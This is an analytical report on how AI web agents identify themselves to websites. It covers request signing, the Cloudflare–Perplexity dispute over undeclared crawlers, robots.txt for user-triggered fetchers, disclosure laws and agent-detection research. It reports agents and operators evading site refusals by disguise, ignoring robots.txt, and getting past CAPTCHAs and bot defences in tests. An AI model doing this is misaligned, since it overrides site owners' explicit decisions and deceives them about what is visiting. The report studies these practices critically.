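The number that sites could check, seven of the 30, is also low partly because of which products the Index covers. Sixteen of the 30 had no clear documentation of how they accessed the web or whether they followed robots.txt. This was especially common among the business platforms, which often reached websites through another company's scraper or search service and so might not have had their own web identity to publish.

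### Who has started signing since

Google added an agent called Google-Agent to its list of crawlers in March 2026 and published instructions for verifying it in May. According to Rijo, Google describes its signatures as experimental and signs only some requests. It advises sites to keep relying on IP addresses and reverse DNS and to use signatures as a supplement. Shopify and the web-hosting company Vercel support Web Bot Auth, and Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for agents on the same foundation.

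The bot-management company DataDome found that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent and its indexing crawler around 12 October (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*). Meta hadn't announced the change, and few of its requests carried a signature.

These are scattered reports of adoption, so we can't compare them directly with the Index's one in 30. They do show that signing has spread well beyond OpenAI, but companies that have adopted it may still send most of their requests unsigned. A site therefore can't treat a missing signature as evidence of bad faith. Meunier and Major say that a site can learn nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, not even whether it is a person or a bot.

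Agents that run on the user's own computer may be the slowest to start signing their requests. A hosted service can keep its private key on its own machines, but if the key were stored in the boots customer's browser, she or any malicious program on her laptop could copy it and sign other requests in the company's name. The browser could ask the company for each signature instead, but then the company would have to be involved in every visit. Loosemore expects some of these agents to be indistinguishable from the customer, and advises organisations to limit important actions whether or not they can detect an agent.

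### The dispute over the standard

Cloudflare published the idea in May 2025 and began accepting signatures in its verified-bot programme that July, before there was an agreed standard. The IETF approved a charter for the working group in October 2025 and set April 2026 as the deadline for a finished specification. But the group did not adopt its first draft until 1 September 2026, Rijo reports. That draft will expire in March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

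Part of the reason may be that the members hadn't agreed on what the standard was for. The minutes of a November 2025 meeting, published by the IETF (2025), record several objections to the whole approach. Alissa Cooper asked whether anyone really cared about a bot's identity or was just using it as a proxy for the bot's behaviour, and she thought it was a poor proxy. In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) similarly argues that a site can use an identity layer to learn who is visiting, but not to decide whether to let an agent in.

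Daniel Gillmor raised the case of Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, using a bot to see what price a shop shows to an anonymous person. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it a different price, and the check becomes worthless. Gillmor also worried that signatures would mainly create a fast lane for large companies. Mark Nottingham, who had helped start the work, saw some advantages in identity but accepted that reputations built over time could favour a few established bots. Meunier replied that the proposal was also meant to secure fair access for bots. By the end, one of the chairs, David Schinazi, acknowledged that many in the room disagreed with the charter.

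Eric Rescorla, who argued at the meeting for protecting anonymous browsing, has since proposed an alternative. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a system that would let a site admit the bots it wants, and limit how many requests they make, without linking any request to a particular sender. This would suit a small operator who behaves well but has no established reputation. It might not help the Consumer Reports bot, because a shop that knew only that its visitor was automated could still refuse to show it the price a person would see.

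## Should agents have to declare themselves?

Signatures only help with operators who choose to send them. An operator can leave its agent unsigned or give it a false name, and many site owners would call it a bad bot for that reason alone. They argue that an operator who expected a welcome would have no reason to hide its agent, so one who hides it probably expects a refusal and gets in by withholding a fact the owner would have wanted to know. On this view, concealment is evidence of a bad purpose, and it is wrong even if the purpose is harmless.

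Cloudflare already applies a version of this to crawlers. Lee writes that when a site disallows AI training, crawlers that aren't open about what they do "will not get the benefit of the doubt".

The strength of the argument depends on what the operator did. An agent running in its user's own browser looks like a person to the site, though nobody has lied. Someone who gives a script Chrome's user-agent string has disguised it, though perhaps only because many sites block unfamiliar programs. The argument is much stronger against an operator whose agent gives its real name, is refused, and returns under another name, because that operator can't claim to have been unsure what the site's owner wanted. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI company Perplexity of switching names in this way.

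### Cloudflare and Perplexity

Perplexity runs a search service that reads web pages and writes answers from them. Its two declared bots are PerplexityBot, which crawls the web for its search index, and Perplexity-User, which fetches a page when somebody asks a question. Corral, Singhal and colleagues reported in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that Cloudflare's customers had disallowed both bots in robots.txt and blocked them with firewall rules. The customers could see the blocks working, but Perplexity still seemed to have their content.

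To find out how, Cloudflare's staff bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody had publicised, much as Li and colleagues had done for their honeysites. They disallowed all bots in each site's robots.txt file and blocked Perplexity's two declared bots at the firewall. When they then asked Perplexity about the sites, it gave details of their contents.

According to Corral and colleagues, when a site blocked the declared bot, requests then came from a visitor identifying itself as Chrome on a Mac. It switched between IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges, and sometimes between networks. Cloudflare fingerprinted this visitor and reported seeing it on tens of thousands of domains, making 3 to 6 million requests a day, against 20 to 25 million from the declared Perplexity-User. If those figures are right, about 11% to 23% of the combined traffic was undeclared.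 When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared visitor too, Perplexity's answers drew on other websites and became vaguer, which suggests that the visitor had been supplying the details.

In the same test, ChatGPT's page-fetching bot, ChatGPT-User, stopped after reading in robots.txt that the site was closed to it. Cloudflare then removed that rule and showed the bot a block page instead. It stopped again, and no undeclared visitor followed. Cloudflare cited OpenAI as an example of good practice, revoked Perplexity's verified-bot status, and added the disguised visitor's fingerprint to its rule for blocking AI crawlers.

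Perplexity denied nearly all of it. According to CyberScoop, spokesperson Jesse Dwyer called the post a "sales pitch", argued that its screenshots showed no content being accessed, and said that the bot Cloudflare had named "isn't even ours". Perplexity's longer reply, *Agents or Bots?* (2025), attributed the 3 to 6 million requests to Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for many customers. Perplexity acknowledged using Browserbase for some specialised tasks, but said these accounted for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also complained that Cloudflare had obscured its methods and declined to answer questions about them.

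If Perplexity's figure is right, Cloudflare overestimated the undeclared traffic more than sixtyfold. That is possible, since customers of a shared browser service are hard to tell apart. Cloudflare didn't publish the logs or the fingerprint that would let an outsider check.

The misattribution defence doesn't explain the test sites. Nobody else had a reason to visit them, and their contents turned up in Perplexity's own answers. If Browserbase fetched those pages, it presumably did so for Perplexity. Daring Fireball's *Cloudflare* (2025) points out that the reply doesn't explain why a generic browser name appeared once a site had refused the declared one. In 2024 the magazine WIRED had reported that a machine "almost certainly operated by Perplexity" was reading pages that the magazine's publisher had closed to bots (quoted by Nieman Lab). There is strong evidence that Perplexity got around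 refusals on the test sites, but much weaker evidence of how often it did so elsewhere.

### Is an agent sent by a user a crawler?

Perplexity's other defence was that the rules for crawlers didn't apply. It didn't dispute making the 20 to 25 million declared requests, but objected to Cloudflare calling them scraping. A crawler goes through millions of pages whether or not anybody has asked about them, whereas Perplexity-User fetches a page because a person has just asked a question. Perplexity says it neither stores the page nor trains on it. Cloudflare's test fits the description of fetching on request, since the requests came only after Cloudflare's staff had asked about the sites.

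Google takes a similar view of its own software. It lists Google-Agent among its "user-triggered fetchers", which "generally ignore robots.txt rules" because a user requested the fetch. Search Engine Journal explains the reasoning by comparing these fetchers to Chrome, which fetches a page when somebody types in its address, whatever robots.txt says.

OpenAI has since moved in the same direction. On 9 December 2025 it removed wording which indicated that ChatGPT-User would comply with robots.txt, PPC Land reported. Cloudflare had praised the bot four months earlier for stopping at a disallowed site. OpenAI now warns in its documentation that the rules "may not apply" because a user initiates the visit.

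Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* reports figures for the first half of 2026 from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User bot reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. TollBit counts every such visit as a bypass, regardless of the operator's policy. Anthropic, by contrast, says all three of its bots obey robots.txt, including the one that fetches pages for users.

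The wording of the original standard partly supports Perplexity and Google. The 1994 text described robots as programs that travel through many pages by following links, and a program that opens one page because its user asked for it isn't doing that. If robots.txt bound every program a person might read with, site owners could dictate their visitors' choice of software. But an agent can request thirty pages to answer one question, and the site owner gets no chance to show the user an advertisement. Robots.txt is also one of the few ways an owner can tell an agent anything before it arrives. Techdirt's *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* (2024) left open whether to extend RFC 9309 to agents directed by users or to write separate norms for them.

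A person's request seems too weak a test for whether an agent can ignore robots.txt, because a person can also ask an agent to copy a shop's entire catalogue. The amount an agent fetches is closer to what worried site owners in 1994. An agent that opens the few pages its user would have opened has about as much reason to consult robots.txt as a browser does. If it goes through the whole site, it is crawling, even if only one person benefits.

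Neither answer settles whether the agent should identify itself. Google-Agent ignores robots.txt but identifies itself, so an owner who objects can still block it at the server. Google's *Changelog* records a guide, added on 17 November 2026, for sites that want to ensure it has access. If Perplexity is right about user-driven agents, Perplexity-User was entitled to ignore robots.txt while identifying itself, but it doesn't follow that Perplexity was entitled to return disguised as Chrome after a firewall had blocked it.

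Anyone defending disguised agents would have to argue that the site owner was wrong to block them. Perplexity comes close to arguing this when it compares blocking assistants to criminalising email clients and web browsers. The comparison has some force if the block keeps a user from something she can't get any other way. Usually, though, she can open the page herself. The owner has declined to serve one piece of software, and the agent operator's wish to sell a convenient service doesn't obviously override that decision.

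### Why an honest agent may do worse

Even a well-meaning operator may have a reason to hide, which weakens the argument against concealment. Lee and Becker hoped for a web on which "being honest about what you do earns you more access, not less". But their post also announced that from 15 September 2026, new domains on Cloudflare would block agents by default on pages with advertisements, so an agent that declared itself could lose access.

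The planned block was based on advertising rather than misconduct. Lee and Becker reasoned that an advertisement shows the owner meant the page for people, so Cloudflare should keep out software that might read it instead. The block would have turned away a verified agent with a perfect record but let in one that passed for a person. Cloudflare dropped the plan in August, but owners can still choose the block. Rijo notes that the intermediate "Disallow" setting exists only for Training, so owners have less choice about agents than about crawlers.

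A rough calculation shows how the incentive works. Suppose each successful visit is worth 1 to the operator and a share *p* of sites admit agents that declare themselves. Sites detect a disguised agent with probability *q*, and each detection costs the operator *c* on top of the lost visit. Then:

- declaring is worth *p* per attempted visit
- hiding is worth (1 − *q*) − *qc*

With invented figures of 70% for *p* and 10% for *q*, the operator does better by hiding the agent unless *c* is greater than 2, meaning that the loss from one detection is greater than the gain from two successful visits.

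For a company like Perplexity the loss can easily be greater than that, because losing verified status affects millions of later requests. Somebody running a free agent on a laptop has no such status to lose, so *c* is close to zero, and hiding is the better choice whenever sites catch disguised agents less often than they turn away honest ones. Reputational penalties therefore work best on companies with an established reputation.

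Better detection of undeclared agents would help. Cloudflare reported that its bot-management system had scored all of Perplexity's undeclared traffic as automated, but agents that drive a real browser at a human pace will be harder to catch. The published evidence can also favour agents that hide their identity. TollBit's figures cover page-fetchers it could identify, so ChatGPT-User appears in them partly because it identifies itself.

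The other remedy is to give agents more reason to declare themselves. A shop has good reason to let a declared agent buy its boots, but a newspaper that relies on advertising has much less reason to let one read its articles, unless somebody pays for the visit. A duty to declare would therefore hinder research agents far more than shopping agents.

### Privacy and anonymous credentials

Even if declaring carried no risk of a block, users might object because sites could track them if each user had their own key. An agent can disclose that it is automated without naming its user, but a site may also want some reason to trust an anonymous visitor. Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare announced with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify on 22 June 2026, are meant to provide that reason. TechSpot reports that sites that already have good evidence that a user is human would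 issue anonymous tokens to the user's browser. The browser could then present them to other sites as proof that a human is involved, or that an agent is acting for one.

PACT relies on blind signatures, which generally work like this:

1. The browser picks a random number and scrambles it.
2. The issuer, perhaps a shop where the user has had an account for years, signs the scrambled number.
3. The browser reverses the scrambling, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The issuer has never seen that number.
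4. The browser shows the number and its signature to another site, which checks them with the issuer's public key.

The second site learns that the issuer vouched for somebody. Even if the site and the issuer shared their records, they couldn't tell from the token who it was.

A critique on the security blog rud.is (2026) accepts most of the cryptography but raises the question of who will issue the tokens, which the June announcement left open. It also predicts a "ratchet". Tokens would begin as a way to skip a tedious puzzle. As more visitors carried them, visitors without one would look more suspicious, and each site would tighten its rules a little. Eventually most of the web would require a token, though nobody had decided that it should. Internet researchers, archives, users of the anonymous browser Tor and people with unusual browsers would be among those shut out.

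Tokens are also transferable, so people could farm and sell them. Issuers could limit how many each user gets, but they would need something stable to count against, and the natural candidate is the user's device. As rud.is points out, tying tokens to devices would bring back much of what people disliked about Web Environment Integrity, a proposal for websites to check that visitors were using trustworthy software. Google's Chromium team shelved that proposal after protests in 2023. The blog's conditions for an acceptable scheme include many independent issuers, a way to appeal, and a guarantee that sites won't penalise visitors without tokens. That guarantee would be hard to enforce, because a site can always find some other reason to distrust a visitor.

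A token, like a signature, doesn't show what the user wants. If people and agents use the same kind of token, a site's owner might not be able to tell from it which one has arrived. That would be enough for some owners, who mainly want to keep out floods of anonymous requests, but not for an owner who wants human readers for advertisements.

### Assistive technology

Some people use software to read or operate websites because they can't easily do it themselves. Screen readers, which speak the contents of a page to blind users, generally don't declare themselves to the sites they read. An AI agent could do more for some of these users, such as completing a badly designed form that a screen reader can't interpret. If agents had to declare themselves, a site that refused agents would shut these users out. An exemption for disabled users would protect them only if they revealed that they were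 disabled.

Google's list shows that a tool can declare itself and still assist its user. Google's Read Aloud service, which turns pages into speech, names itself in its user-agent string. It belongs to the same class as Google-Agent, and tools in that class generally ignore robots.txt. A site owner can recognise Read Aloud as a reading aid because it does nothing else. But a general-purpose agent sends the same name for every user, so the owner can't tell from the name whether the user is blind or just in a hurry.

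Site owners can also challenge a suspected bot instead of blocking it, which Corral and colleagues recommend as a way to let real people through. But a disabled user may be unable to complete the challenge. An owner who gives customers no accessible way to do something themselves has a weak case for refusing an agent that does it for them.

### Competition and gatekeeping

Perplexity warned of a "two-tiered internet" in which access depends on whether infrastructure companies have approved a person's tools. New companies would suffer most, because a site risks much less by refusing a start-up it has never heard of than by refusing Google's search crawler. Lee and Becker argue that crawlers serving both search and training give established search companies an advantage, which gives newcomers a reason to be evasive.

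TollBit's figures suggest that most sites don't use robots.txt to disallow newcomers that declare themselves. Most of the newest page-fetchers appear on the disallow lists of fewer than 10% of the European sites studied. The figure is 9% for Anthropic's Claude-User and 13% for Perplexity-User, although both reach 26% in North America. Sites disallow ChatGPT-User most, and it belongs to the best-known of the three companies. So declaring a bot can lead more sites to disallow it if its operator is famous. But a newcomer also has to get past bot-management software that blocks unverified bots by default, which robots.txt figures don't measure.

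The objection to gatekeeping is about who decides which bots are legitimate. In the Perplexity dispute, Cloudflare collected the evidence, made the accusation and imposed the penalty, while selling the product that would keep Perplexity out. Perplexity argued that a company unable to tell an assistant from a malicious scraper shouldn't be deciding what counts as legitimate traffic. In Cloudflare's defence, its customers had complained first, and they had already refused these bots in two different ways. Enforcing a customer's explicit block needs less justification than deciding for everyone which bots are good. The process would still be fairer if an accused operator could see the evidence and appeal to somebody other than Cloudflare. Cloudflare Radar, its public dashboard, listed Perplexity-User as an AI assistant in June 2026, though a listing alone doesn't mean that Cloudflare had verified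 it again.

These objections count against making every agent name its user or obtain a company's approval. They are much weaker against a narrower duty not to give a false name, especially after a site has refused the agent access. A blind user, a small developer and a privacy-minded shopper can all meet that duty without saying who they are, though they would lose access to some sites. Testers like the Consumer Reports bot would need an exception, because they can't do their job if the shop knows what they are.

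### Telling people

When software talks to a person, hiding that it is software can do harm unrelated to server load or advertising. A forum member who asks whether some walking boots leak will give more weight to the reply "mine lasted three winters" if she thinks a person wrote it. Software that posts this reply misleads her, even if the boots are excellent and its operator doesn't sell them.

Reddit began labelling automated accounts on their profiles on 31 March 2026. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* describes two labels. "Developer Platform App" marks software built with Reddit's own tools, and "App" marks other automated accounts that Reddit has identified or whose developers have registered them. Reddit encourages people to keep separate accounts for themselves and their bots, because any account that uses automation will carry a label. It still removes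 spam and malicious bots, and reports taking down about 100,000 accounts a day.

If an unlabelled account behaves like software, for example by posting too fast, Reddit may ask for confirmation that a person is behind it, and may restrict the account if it fails. According to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, Reddit expects these checks to be rare. It prefers passkeys, which let someone log in by unlocking a phone or computer. It is also considering outside services such as World ID, which uses biometrics to show that a user is human. It regards government ID as a last resort.

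Reddit admits that a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something". A person could unlock the phone and then let an agent write for the rest of the day. Reddit isn't labelling posts that people write with AI, and lets communities set their own standards for them. Readers can therefore learn from the label how an account operates, but not whether a person or AI wrote a particular sentence.

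Developers have more reason to register their bots on Reddit than on the open web, because a labelled bot that keeps the rules can stay, while an unlabelled one risks restrictions. Readers may pay less attention to an account marked "App". That hardly matters for a bot that posts football scores, but it matters most for a bot whose influence depends on seeming human, which is the kind Reddit most wants to find and the least likely to register.

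### What the law requires

California's bot disclosure law has been in force since 1 July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to communicate with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the operator also intends to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

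An enforcer therefore has to prove a lot about the operator's state of mind. Suppose the manufacturer had set up a bot to pose as a satisfied hiker and write the forum post about the boots. The law was written for cases much like this, but the manufacturer could still claim that it had forgotten the label or had thought everybody would realise the hiker was a bot. A hobbyist who built the same bot to see whether people would believe it would probably not be violating the law, since the hobbyist would be neither selling anything nor seeking votes.

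The law also covers only accounts whose activity is almost entirely automated, so it may not apply to an agent that occasionally posts from its user's own account. California has since adopted a different test for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Since January 2026, their operators have had to disclose that the chatbot is AI whenever a reasonable person would mistake it for a human, whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

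Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act applies the same approach much more widely. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI systems intended to interact directly with people have had to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The rule doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some systems used in law enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. A regulator can examine what the system tells people without asking why its maker left the notice out. The drawback of such a simple rule is that it also covers cases in which nobody has lost anything by not knowing.

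Neither law makes an agent declare itself to a website. When the boots agent places an order, it deals with the shop's server, and there may be no person to inform. Suppose it instead messages a private seller on a marketplace, from its user's account, to ask whether a second-hand pair is still available. The California law almost certainly doesn't apply, because the question is genuine and the user does most of the account's posting herself. The seller has a better claim to be told under Article 50, since the message doesn't make it obvious that software wrote it. But the agent's developer could reply that the system is intended to interact with its user, and that its contact with the seller is incidental.

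## Can behaviour separate harmless agents from harmful ones?

A site owner who can't learn much from an agent's name can still watch what it does. The outdoor shop would want to know whether a visitor is an agent and whether it is doing harm. Researchers made a lot of progress on detecting agents in 2026, at least under controlled conditions. Detecting harm is a different problem, because a reliable agent detector would flag both the boots customer's agent and a thief's agent.

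### Recognising an agent

Most bot detectors sort visitors into people and bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested how such detectors handle agents. They trained four models on data about people and bots, using features such as mouse movement, clicks and typing speed. They ran the models on 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three of the models classified 39.1%, 34.5% and 30.0% of the agent sessions as human, while the fourth classified them all as bots. When the researchers trained three models with "agent" as a third category, all three identified every agent in each of ten runs.

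The paper attributes the original errors to the missing category. But the new training data also included the models' first examples of agents, and the paper acknowledges that a two-way detector would have classified agents as bots if its training data had labelled them that way. The third category is still useful to an owner who wants to treat a shopping agent differently from a password guesser.

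The perfect score comes from a narrow test. Software generated the bots' clicks and pauses from statistical distributions. The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to check that visitors are human. These people had no need to type or scroll, whereas the agents filled in forms and read articles, so a model could have identified the agents by their typing alone. The researchers still found every agent after removing the features that depended on the task, but all the agent sessions came from Claude using one automation tool, Playwright.

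Fayolle and colleagues studied technical traits instead of behaviour, and tested whether common defences stop agents. They set up sites with nine defence settings, from a robots.txt file to CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's bot-blocking tools, and sent six agents and some older scraping tools to them. OpenClaw, a free agent program, got past all nine settings, as did Claude for Chrome with one of the two language models tested.

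The researchers could still tell the agents apart. A classifier that combined the IP address, the opening encryption message and the browser's traits identified the visiting tool with 99.3% accuracy. Browser traits alone gave 93.1%. ChatGPT agent, for example, always reported a screen of 1,280 by 960 pixels, which no other tool in the study did. Modes that some developers advertised as stealthy often made their agents easier to recognise. But the human visits in the data came from the researchers' own two Linux machines, and a shop's customers would vary far more.

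In FP-Agent, Wang and colleagues compared their seven agents with 56 students who did the same flight-booking, shopping and forum tasks. Several agents filled each field in one go, and the rest typed faster and much more regularly than the students. The agents' mouse pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. A classifier using such behaviour earned an F1 score of 0.999. (F1 combines the share of a group's members that a classifier finds with the share of its labels for that group that are right, and 1 is perfect.) When the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score fell as low as 0.63. Adding browser traits kept it above 0.93.

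A real website has many more than three kinds of page, and the classifier can't identify an agent that wasn't in its training data. With both sets of features, though, its score levelled off after about a minute, so a shop that had trained it on the boots agent might recognise that agent well before it reached the checkout.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, sent six agents through seven test pages, 30 times each, and compared them with 30 people and three traditional crawlers. One page had a button that appeared only when the mouse passed over a panel, and another responded after a delay. How visitors interacted with the pages was enough to tell the agents from one another and from people without error. Network traits were much less informative, because the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sent almost identical ones. All 30 people used a laptop belonging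 to the researchers, so the network results for humans partly reflect that one machine. The researchers expect accuracy to fall as agents change, and didn't test it on later versions.

A site that collects this kind of data can probably recognise today's common agents, though less reliably than the near-perfect scores suggest. Many sites don't collect it. Wang and colleagues also tested Cloudflare's free tools, which fully blocked only one of the seven agents. That agent was Manus, and it was probably blocked because it identified itself.

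### What the traces come from

Choudhary and colleagues could find every agent from just two features: how often the browser reported mouse movement, and how much the length of clicks varied. Both depend on the automation software, which doesn't produce the stream of small movements that a hand does. They had expected to detect an agent's reasoning, and had designed four other features around the way an agent pauses while its language model reads the page and then acts in a burst. None of those four were necessary, so they describe their detector as identifying "automation pipelines" rather than thought.

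A simple script with no language model would presumably leave the same traces if it used the same software. The study couldn't check this, because its bots were synthetic. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that agents can access a website in nearly all the ways that people and traditional bots can, and that scripts can pose as agents by using tools made for agents. So even a confident "agent" label is partly a guess about what controls the software.

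None of these studies tested whether a detector could recognise an agent's purpose. The researchers gave all the agents harmless tasks, so they had no harmful sessions for comparison. Wang and colleagues say they set out to detect agents "regardless of intent". *Whose Agent Are You?* identifies only the program, such as Skyvern, and not the person who sent it.

The defences in Fayolle and colleagues' study didn't sort agents by purpose. Nearly all the agents had the same job, filling in a three-field form, yet the defences stopped some and admitted others. ChatGPT agent, which signs its requests, couldn't get past a Cloudflare check that OpenClaw passed.

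### The same scan by a defender and an intruder

Some behaviour, such as guessing strangers' passwords, is harmful whoever does it. Many other actions are dual use, meaning they can serve either harmless or harmful purposes.

A scan for security flaws is the standard example of harmless and harmful agents behaving alike. The scanner works out which programs a site runs, compares them with published lists of flaws, and tests whether each flaw is present. A defender uses the resulting list of weaknesses to decide what to repair, and an intruder uses it to decide where to break in. Until then, both may send exactly the same requests.

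In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied the logs of 36 websites run by their university. They removed 294,362 requests from three sources, which they identified as the university's own vulnerability scanners and similar tools. They could identify these sources because they knew whose addresses they were. An outsider with the same logs might well have mistaken the scanners for a persistent attacker.

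Behaviour after the scan may reveal more, since an intruder who finds a flaw is likely to use it. But by then the damage may be done, and hired testers also exploit what they find to show that the flaws are real.

Ordinary reading can also be dual use. Suppose someone asks an agent to find out everything it can about a woman, and it reads her employer's staff page, her running club's results and an old interview in a local paper. The person asking might be an old friend, a recruiter or a stalker. Each website's records would show only one visitor opening one public page, so no software could detect the stalker from one site's records alone.

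### What ignoring robots.txt shows

A site could instead look for behaviour that disregards the site owner's wishes, such as fetching pages that robots.txt disallows. Several researchers have counted these fetches.

Over 40 days in early 2025, Kim and colleagues studied 130 bots that gave a recognisable name. On one busy site, they used four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The first had almost no restrictions. The second asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third confined most of them to one part of the site, and the fourth asked most of them to stay out entirely. Compliance fell as the rules got stricter, averaging 62% of the bots' activity for the delay, 31% for the partial restriction and 26% for the complete ban.

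These figures are hard to interpret as a measure of good faith. Nine of the 34 bots in the delay test never read the file, and some of those still complied, probably because they already visited slowly. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User scored 13% under the partial restriction but 100% under the complete ban, which is odd if the scores reflect a consistent policy. Bots can also break a rule they haven't seen yet, and fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked the file within a week. Some offenders may have been impostors, since Kim and colleagues found signs that other bots were using well-known names.

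Fayolle and colleagues' experiment gives another reason for caution. Of the tools they sent to a site whose robots.txt file disallowed them, only Scrapy, a scraping program, stayed out, because it obeys the file by default. The same researchers sent every tool, so the difference came from a choice by Scrapy's developers, not from the purpose of the visit.

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, asked AI services questions about pages on their own test sites and watched which requests arrived. Anthropic's page-fetcher had read robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. The researchers never saw OpenAI's or xAI's fetcher request the file. The test sites allowed all bots, so neither company broke a rule, but apparently neither fetcher would have detected one. Not requesting the file is consistent with OpenAI's stated policy for visits a user asks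 for, while xAI's documentation doesn't cover the subject.

On the open web, the most widely quoted figures come from TollBit, which has a commercial interest in them. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reported that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, four times the earlier share. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* gave a later average of about 30%. For the first half of 2026, PPC Land reported that about 15% of identified page-fetching agents had reached disallowed pages on European sites. The European figure is a share of agents and the earlier ones are shares of requests, so the lower number doesn't show that behaviour improved. PPC Land also warns that a low count for a new agent may only mean that few sites have named it in their robots.txt files.

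A site owner can learn something from an agent's record with robots.txt about how its developer treats owners' preferences, but the record is weak evidence of harm. An agent that opens a disallowed page to answer one question may break the owner's rule without hurting anybody, and a thief's agent could obey the file perfectly, because robots.txt has no rule about stolen cards. The evidence is stronger when an operator has been refused and finds another way in, as Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing, but even that shows only that the operator was willing to ignore the owner to get the page.

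### When a person and an agent share a session

The detection studies treat each session as the work of either a person or an agent, but a real session can involve both. The boots customer might look around the shop herself, ask her agent to compare three pairs and fill in her address, then take over to pay. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, report that such switches are common on Cloudflare's network, though they don't say how common. Their evidence comes from Precursor, a tool that monitors behaviour throughout a visit. In one 24-hour period it made 206 million evaluations across about 73,000 sites.

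A CAPTCHA at the start of the boots customer's visit would test only her, and the agent would then continue in a session that had already passed the test. Continuous monitoring could detect the handover, but the sudden change in behaviour might mean either that she had asked for help or that somebody had taken over her account. Lee and Elmore write that it is "important to understand the intent" in these cases, so that owners don't block visits they want. However, Precursor's signals, such as the rhythm of the cursor, can't show intent.

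A single label for the whole session wouldn't help an online shop much. A shop worried about advertising needs to know who looked at each page, while one worried about fraud needs to know who placed the order and whether the customer had approved it. The shop would have to judge each action separately, and the published accuracy figures don't measure how well a detector can do that.

### Why most flagged agents could be harmless

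Suppose a company did build a detector for harm, and that it was rather good. A shop uses it on 100,000 agent sessions, of which 1% are harmful. The detector catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. These are invented figures, but they lead to a result that would surprise many owners:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
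| Harmless | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

Only 950 of the 5,900 flagged sessions, or about 16%, are harmful. The detector classifies 95% of each group correctly, but there are 99 times as many harmless sessions as harmful ones, so the 5% of harmless sessions it wrongly flags far outnumber the harmful sessions it catches.

In general, if a share *r* of sessions is harmful, and the detector catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the harmful share of flagged sessions is *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*). With the same detector, that share would be 68% if one session in ten were harmful, and 95% if half were. Its flags would therefore be correct much more often on a login page under attack than on a quiet product page. Test scores can mislead for the same reason. Choudhary and colleagues trained and tested their three-category models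 on equal numbers of people, bots and agents, a mix that no shop would see.

One model, which used a single feature, labelled every visitor an agent. It therefore detected every agent, and a vendor could truthfully advertise it as catching 100% of agents.

In the shop's case, catching more of the harmful sessions would barely help. Even if the detector caught all 1,000, only 17% of flagged sessions would be harmful. Reducing false flags would help far more. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions instead of 5%, about half of the flagged sessions would be harmful, and at 0.1%, about 91% would be.

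The shop could also put flagged sessions through a second, equally accurate check. About 78% of those that failed both would be harmful, but the shop would miss nearly 100 harmful sessions instead of 50. This works only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. Two detectors that both measure mouse movement would probably flag many of the same innocent visitors. A visitor's history is a better second source, though a new customer's agent has none. Lee and Elmore similarly distinguish risk, which belongs to a particular action, from trust, which a visitor builds up over time. In their example, somebody ringing your doorbell repeatedly at night is alarming until you see that it is your best friend.

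If 16% of the sessions a detector flags are harmful, its usefulness depends on what the shop does with a flag. Blocking every flagged session turns away about five harmless agents for each harmful one. That makes sense only if the average harmful session costs the shop more than five times what a harmless one is worth, which is plausible for stolen cards but much less so for price scraping. If the shop instead asked the customer to confirm the order on her phone, it would lose less money when it flagged a harmless agent.

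Cloudflare plans to offer several responses. One is a queue that slows legitimate agents without refusing them. Another, called "Poison", feeds suspected bots false content, such as fake prices or stock levels. Cloudflare intends it for unauthorised bots, but if the shop used it on everything our detector flagged, more than four-fifths of the agents that received false prices would be harmless, and many would pass those prices on to customers.

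### Harm that no single visit causes

Even a perfect detector of harmful sessions would miss harm that arises only when many harmless sessions add up. When Chen and colleagues asked a question about a page, OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers typically requested the page once, while xAI's typically sent six requests, some at the same time. The researchers also made their server return errors with a Retry-After line, which specifies how long to wait before trying again. None of the services waited as instructed. After a temporary server error, OpenAI's fetcher sent between three and eight requests for one question, while Anthropic's stopped after one.

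A web server can easily handle six requests. But if a river is rising and 10,000 people ask their AI assistants about the local council's flood page within ten minutes, six requests per question add up to 100 a second, compared with about 17 if each question took only one. If the server starts to fail, retries add more. All this can happen without anyone doing anything wrong or any individual visit looking suspicious.

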